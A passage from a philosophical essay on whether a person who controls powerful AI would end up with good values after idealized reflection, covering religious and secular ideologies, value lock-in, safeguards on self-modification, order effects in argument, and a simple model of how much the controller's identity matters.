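The philosopher Alvin Plantinga makes a related argument in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). He argues that we can't judge whether faith is rational separately from whether God exists, though critics often call faith irrational either way. If God exists, God may well have given people a capacity to sense this, and belief that comes from it would be no more irrational than trusting your memory. So engineers who told an AI to discount religious experience as a bias would already be taking a side on whether God exists.

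Even if one religion is true, we can expect idealization to overturn many religious beliefs. Of roughly 8.2 billion people, about 2.4 billion are Christians and 2 billion are Muslims, and the two religions disagree about whether Jesus was the son of God. If Christianity is true, about 70% of humanity would have to change their minds about something central. If Islam is true, about 75% would, and if neither is true, more than half would.

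Even if a controller's religion were true, it also wouldn't necessarily lead her to build a hell. Christianity and Islam both leave damnation to God, and Althaus and Harris know of no serious theologian who has called for people to create a hell. They expect most believers to consider the idea blasphemous. Many Christians also believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the damned cease to exist. Learning more about her religion might make a devout controller more likely to leave punishment to God. Althaus and Harris worry mainly about believers who are confused or looking for an excuse to be cruel, and about those who try to fulfill prophecies themselves.

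Even a proof that God exists would not make everyone want the same things. John Stuart Mill wrote that he would not call any being good unless it was good in the sense he applied to other people. If such a being could send him to hell for refusing, "to hell I will go". Someone who learned that God punishes people forever might accept the fact and still refuse to call God good.

A rule against doubting can also be sensible for someone whose religion is true. Saul Kripke's puzzle is that if you know something, you know that any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems that you should ignore such evidence. Gilbert Harman answered that even misleading evidence can destroy your knowledge, and then you are no longer entitled to dismiss it. But this gives a believer a reason to avoid the evidence in the first place, especially when AI models can persuade people of conspiracy theories.

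Under idealization, though, she would know all the facts and reason well, so misleading evidence couldn't fool her. If her religion were true, she would keep it without the rule. The rule would change her idealized values only if her beliefs were false or the AI idealized her badly. A believer who is confident in her religion but not in the AI therefore has a reasonable objection to this particular AI, but a weaker one to idealization itself.

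In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, about 72% of philosophers who specialize in religion accepted or leaned toward belief in God, compared with about 15% of all the philosophers at the departments surveyed. The specialists may believe more often because they know the arguments about God best and find them convincing, or because believers are more interested in the subject to begin with. If 15% of philosophers are believers and they are about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to specialize in religion, then 72% of the specialists will be believers even if nobody changes their mind.

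The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion about their histories. Believers had typically been religious before they took up the subject, so selection probably explains most of the difference. Among those who had changed their minds, more had moved away from belief in God than toward it, but this is only weak evidence against religion. In a field that starts out with many more believers than atheists, more people will lose their faith than gain it even if believers and atheists are equally likely to switch.

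### The same questions about secular ideologies

Secular ideologies can also contain factual beliefs, terminal values and rules against doubting. Nazis believed false theories about race, many of them hated Jews, and Rudolf Hess told them that "the Führer is always right". The Khmer Rouge, the communists who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan that their organization couldn't make mistakes.

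Former communists often kept their values when they lost their faith in the party. The Italian novelist Ignazio Silone, who described his break with communism in *The God That Failed* (1949), remained a socialist. He had stopped believing that the party would bring about a just society, but he still wanted one. An idealized Silone might agree with other people about far more than he did as a party member.

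Antisemitic beliefs taught under the Nazis persisted in some Germans despite half a century of evidence about what Nazism had done. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans of different ages. People who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Most Germans of that generation were not extreme antisemites, however, and those who were may never have examined what they learned as children.

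The same questions apply to liberals. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that dangerous ideologies can seem reasonable to those who hold them, and cited American support for the mass killing of suspected communists in Indonesia in 1965–66. Althaus agreed that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but blamed fanatical anti-communism and said the killings violated liberal principles. Another reader pointed out that Marxists defend communism in much the same way, by saying that Stalin betrayed it. Althaus answered that liberal governments had to hide what they were doing from their own institutions, whereas communism concentrates power in one party by design.

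His answer may be a good defense of liberal institutions, but it doesn't show that a liberal's values would survive idealization. A liberal may favor freedom because she thinks free people are happier and richer. If an AI could make people happier by running their lives, she would have to decide whether she wanted freedom for its own sake, a question she might never have allowed herself to ask. Anyone who expects a communist to lose his faith on reflection but a liberal to keep hers needs a reason that doesn't assume liberalism is right.

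Unquestioned commitments vary in how much they threaten other people. Althaus and Harris note that someone can treat human rights as sacred and still accept a very wide range of futures, because respecting those rights mostly requires not killing or torturing people. Obedience to a long list of religious rules excludes far more futures. B could still get most of what B wanted if a controller refused ever to reconsider her belief that torture is wrong, but B might be better off with an empty universe if she refused to reconsider a belief that nearly everyone belongs in hell.

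## Whether the person would accept reflection, and whether its path decides the result

A controller's idealized values affect other people only if she acts on them. She might never find out what she would want on reflection, or she might find out and refuse to go along with it. Suppose B would keep 80% of the value under her idealized values but only 5% under her present ones, and there is a one-in-five chance that she will reflect and act on the result. On average, B keeps

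0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

or a fifth of the value, even though her idealized values are quite close to B's.

Whether she would accept reflection depends a lot on what she tells the AI to do. If she tells it to work out what she would want on reflection and then do that, she has to agree only once. If she gives it one task at a time, it keeps acting on her present values until she decides to reconsider them. Some people in these debates expect companies to build AI systems that simply follow instructions, which would make the second case more likely.

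### Whether a ruler would reflect at all

Stein-Perlman doubts that Putin would reflect much, and the exchange this prompted in the discussion of *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* gives some reasons why he might not. People don't like changing their minds, and Putin might not listen if an AI told him something that was strange, contradicted his convictions, or implied he was a bad person. He might not even make himself more intelligent.

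Habryka has trouble imagining this. Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, and he probably doesn't want to die, so he could spend centuries or millennia improving himself as slowly as he liked. Habryka doubts that Putin would ever want to be less intelligent than he was the day before, and thinks Putin would have to work to stay the same for that long.

This is a good argument that Putin would become more intelligent, since intelligence helps with almost any goal, but a weaker argument that he would reconsider his goals. One participant points out that he could learn a great deal about the world without examining his values, and might even lock them in, since that would be rational by the values he already has. Another expects him to clear the plaque from his brain and take drugs that help him think, but doesn't see why this would make him compassionate. This participant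 doesn't think Putin is unusual, because many people in Britain, America or Switzerland also have no interest in examining their values, though people who enjoy philosophy may find this hard to believe.

### Turning down a wiser self

A controller might be willing to reflect only within limits. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, expect some people to accept the results of reflection only if it leaves certain beliefs alone, such as a religion, environmentalism, or an overwhelming concern for biological humans. Politicians already do this when they pick advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong.

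Other people might reject the results of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that you are about to buy your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of earnest reflection you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify caring more about your partner than about anyone else. You would probably still buy the present. They guess that most people today would find the idea of such reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their reflective self unpleasantly alien.

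A wiser self could try to explain its reasons, but an argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought may not persuade you now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest might well understand after enough lessons, but only if he wanted to take them.

Some people refuse on principle to accept what reflection would lead them to value. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggests that when two people argue about what is right, they are both guessing at what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. One reader replied that if a computer proved he would devote his life to cleaning outhouses after hearing every argument, he would think less of the self who had heard them: "He's not in charge, I am."

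That reader has a point about ends, but his wiser self might also have noticed that he was wrong about means, and he would presumably want to know that. A controller could ask her AI to correct only her mistakes about means, which would leave her disagreements with other people about ends unchanged.

### Changing yourself before you understand

Even a controller who wants to reflect could do things in the wrong order. The reply to Habryka that imagines a better-informed Hitler also imagines him gaining control over his own mind before he learns anything new. This Hitler realizes that learning might change his values and is horrified that he could become more like the Jews, so he makes his Nazi ideals permanent. He later learns that Jews didn't cause the things he blamed on them, but his ideals stay the same. Both versions of Hitler end up with the same knowledge and abilities, but only the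 one who learns first gives up his hatred.

Someone objected that this Hitler would be making a mistake by his own standards. If he hates Jews only because he thinks they cause harm, his hatred is a means, and turning it into an end would get in the way of his other ends. That seems right, but to avoid the mistake he would have to know that his hatred was only a means, and he hasn't learned that yet. Another participant thought that locking in your values is so strange that few people would try it, especially with an AI they could ask for advice first. Religious believers who are afraid of losing their faith are an exception.

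The risk of lock-in weakens Habryka's argument about long lives. Suppose that each year a controller has a small chance a of seriously reconsidering her values and a small chance b of locking them in, and that whichever happens first is final. The chance that she ever reconsiders is then roughly

a / (a + b)

If a is 1% and b is zero, she is over 99% likely to reconsider within 500 years. If b is also 1%, she has only a 50% chance of ever reconsidering, even if she lives forever.

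She may not be able to learn everything before she changes herself. Someone who learns all the facts while still reasoning badly may fit them into what he already believes, and teaching him to reason better already changes his mind. One participant doubts that anyone can separate learning from changing, because finding out that your spouse has cheated on you also changes who you are. Still, you can recover from that discovery or learn that it was a misunderstanding, whereas the Hitler who locks in his ideals makes sure that nothing he learns can undo the change. An AI could allow changes that later learning can reverse and delay the rest, unless the controller ordered it to hurry.

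### Trial changes and earlier selves

People in the same discussion suggested safer ways to change yourself. In one scheme, you try out a change for a while, and then the AI restores your earlier mind. You read a record of what you thought and did during the trial and decide whether to make the change again.

The right length for a trial depends on what might go wrong. A short trial is best for catching a change that sounded good but has a terrible side effect, because you want to stop it before it does much damage. But a short trial won't reveal a slow drift over thousands of changes, each of which seems reasonable. The usual illustration is a story by Scott Alexander in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very peaceful. When he gets the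 same offer again and again, he keeps accepting, because he compares himself only with how he was one pill earlier and sees little to worry about. After 100 pills he has 37% of his original reluctance, and after 500 he has less than 1%.

Comparing every change with the original would reveal the drift. Another participant therefore suggests keeping your present self, whom your future self would have to persuade before removing any safeguard. He would also like the AI to reset his mind if the universe ever filled with paperclips or torture chambers. But he wouldn't want to forbid everything that now seems odd to him, because if he had been an ancient Roman, he would have wanted to be free to abolish slavery.

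Derek Parfit described a version of this safeguard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate in a few years. He fears he will have lost his ideals by then, so he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, whatever his older self says. Most of us sympathize with him because we like his ideals. But a young fanatic could make the same arrangement to stop himself from becoming tolerant, and it would work equally well.

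The earlier self may also be easy to fool. A much more intelligent future self might be able to persuade it of anything, so its approval would prove little. The trial scheme has a similar weakness, because someone who likes his new values during the trial has a reason to leave a misleading record. An honest AI could keep the record instead, but the safeguard would then depend more on the AI than on the earlier self.

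Even an earlier self whom nobody can fool faces a dilemma about changing its values, which the philosopher Agnes Callard describes in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018). If your new values are continuous with your old ones, you have only worked out what you already cared about and haven't really changed. If they aren't, your old values give you no reason to adopt them. So an earlier self can approve changes that its own values support, but seems to have no basis for approving any others.

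Callard answers that people can aspire to values they don't yet fully have. Someone might take a music class because she dimly senses something in music worth loving, although she can't hear it yet. A controller could come to care about strangers in this way, but only if she already suspected they were worth caring about.

### Which idealized self?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith doubts that a controller has only one wiser self to listen to or ignore. He imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who knows everything and has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. He says that this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to someone as limited as Carlsmith. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a ridiculously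 serious mistake.

Galaxy Joe, a candidate for Carlsmith's idealized self, may have discovered something precious or become alien. If what is good for Carlsmith is just whatever his idealized self would want, no independent truth settles which. The answer depends on whether the process that produced galaxy Joe was the right one, and Carlsmith finds problems with every way of choosing a process.

The simplest definition of the right process of reflection is that it gives a person all the facts. But if a novel contained no falsehoods and turned nearly all its readers into egoists, an altruist would have to read it to learn everything. She would call it brainwashing beforehand and say afterward that it had opened her eyes. Her present wishes could determine the process instead, but these may conflict, and some people would choose a process that locks in their ignorance. Letting her idealized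 wishes determine it would make the definition circular. Requiring her to approve of the process once it is over doesn't help either, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would also be grateful for the brainwashing.

Checking each step more carefully doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking about every step for a thousand years, then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. He concludes that people can't leave the question of what to value entirely to an idealized self, and that at some point they have to decide who to be.

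If he is right, whoever chooses the process partly chooses the result. In the discussion of *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, one of Habryka's critics argues that the essay's conclusion therefore depends more on how the extrapolation works than on Putin's psychology. Habryka replies that a bad process would be a problem for everyone and is no reason to expect Putin's results in particular to be worse. That is a fair defense of the comparison between Putin and other people, but it doesn't show that Putin's idealized values would be good. Someone would also have to persuade the dictator to accept a process that makes him kinder.

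### Whether the order of arguments decides the result

Even with a fixed process, chance might affect the result. Carlsmith points out that this happens all the time in ordinary life. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, and you move to Delaware with her and start reading Seneca. If you had met someone else, you might now have different values.

In 2008 Marcello, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays on ethics, objected to extrapolating anyone's values. He argued that your mood when you hear an argument could influence whether you come to trust it, and that this could influence which arguments you trust later. Others have gone further and said that hearing arguments in the right order could convince a person of almost anything.

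For purely factual questions, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter to a perfect reasoner. If one piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by four and another halves them, together they double the odds in either order. Values may not work like this. Suppose someone rates how much animals matter from 0 to 10, and each argument she hears moves her rating halfway toward its conclusion. She starts at 5. If she hears an argument for 10 and then an argument for 0, she moves to 7.5 and ends at 3.75. If she hears them in the opposite order, she moves to 2.5 and ends at 6.25.

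One defender of extrapolation replied that the person would learn about this effect along with everything else. Most people don't want their values to depend on the order in which they heard things, so they would keep reflecting until they found values that didn't. In the example, she could consider both orders and take the average, which brings her back to 5.

This reply is sensible, but knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found with philosophers who already knew about the trolley cases. An AI could help by showing her where each order would lead. The harder problem is that there may be more than one stable set of values she could have reached. A participant in the discussion of *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* describes someone who loves the feeling of heat in his mouth and doesn't know that hot soup and chili peppers cause it in different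 ways. Once he finds out, he could value high temperatures, spiciness, both or neither, and he might be content with any of these. He could ask the AI to choose for him, but he would first have to tell it how. Averaging the results doesn't always help. If half the possible orders make a woman a utilitarian and the other half make her a devout Catholic, there may be no position halfway between them that she could believe in.

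The claim that a person could end up almost anywhere still seems exaggerated. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they can. Different results may also all be good. One defender of extrapolation imagines 1,000 copies of a thoughtful AI researcher who live together comfortably and debate what to do with the universe until a large majority agrees. He accepts that small changes at the start might lead them to very different futures, but he would be fairly happy with one picked at random. His confidence probably depends on whose copies they are, and he might not feel the same about 1,000 copies of Stalin.

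### When it matters less who the controller is

If chance has a large influence on where each person ends up, it may not matter very much who the controller is, even if people never converge. Suppose we could place idealized values on a single scale and run each person's reflection many times, with the arguments in a different order each time. One person's results would vary from run to run. Call this the within-person variance, and assume it is the same for everyone. People would also differ in their average results. Call this the between-person variance. The share of all the variation that is due to who the person is, which we can call the identity share, is then

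identity share = between-person / (between-person + within-person)

The typical distance between two runs of the same person's reflection is √(2 × within-person). For two different people, it is √(2 × between-person + 2 × within-person). Here are two cases:

| | Identity matters most | Chance matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Between-person variance | 9 | 1 |
| Within-person variance | 1 | 9 |
| Identity share | 90% | 10% |
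| Typical distance, same person twice | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Typical distance, two different people | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Different people end up equally far apart in both cases, so neither is convergence. But in the first case, your values end up much closer to those from another run of your own reflection than to a stranger's. In the second they are hardly any closer, so you would have little reason to fight for control. That isn't very comforting if small differences in values matter a lot, because your reflection could easily lead you to a future you would have considered nearly worthless had it gone differently.

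Cotton-Barratt sees little reason to prefer his own idealized values to another reasonable person's, which assumes something like the second case. One reader objected that people's idealized values would probably still be correlated with their present views, culture and background, and might be partly selfish. Cotton-Barratt agreed that he might have personal reasons to prefer some outcomes, and that the range of outcomes should probably look quite different from what he had assumed. He thought he hadn't worked this out properly because he didn't really believe that people's values would end up so different.

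Even if people's present views correlate with the views they would reach after reflection, identity may not matter most. If people differ only in their starting views, and these have a correlation of r with their final views, identity accounts for r² of the variation in final views. A correlation of 0.5 gives a share of 25%, and a share of 90% requires a correlation of about 0.95. Nobody knows the real correlation, because nobody can reflect for a thousand years and then repeat the process from the same starting point.

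The objection about selfishness is stronger. The order in which a controller hears arguments might largely determine whether she ends up thinking it is good to create extra happy people. But if she is selfish and remains so, she will want the galaxies for herself whatever the order. The identity share could therefore be low for abstract moral questions and close to 100% for the question of who gets what.

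How much the controller's identity matters also depends on how she uses her AI. As with the random walks, averaging many runs would cancel most of the chance variation. With 100 independent runs, the within-person variance in the second case falls from 9 to 0.09 and the identity share rises from 10% to 92%, so the result would depend mostly on who the controller was.

A low identity share can also hide a rare danger. Suppose that 1% of people have a 30% chance of ending up wanting to fill the universe with torment, and everyone else has a 0.1% chance. Even people in the 1% usually don't end up wanting this, so chance accounts for most of the variation, and the identity share is only about 22%. But giving control to one of them instead of someone else would make that outcome 300 times as likely.
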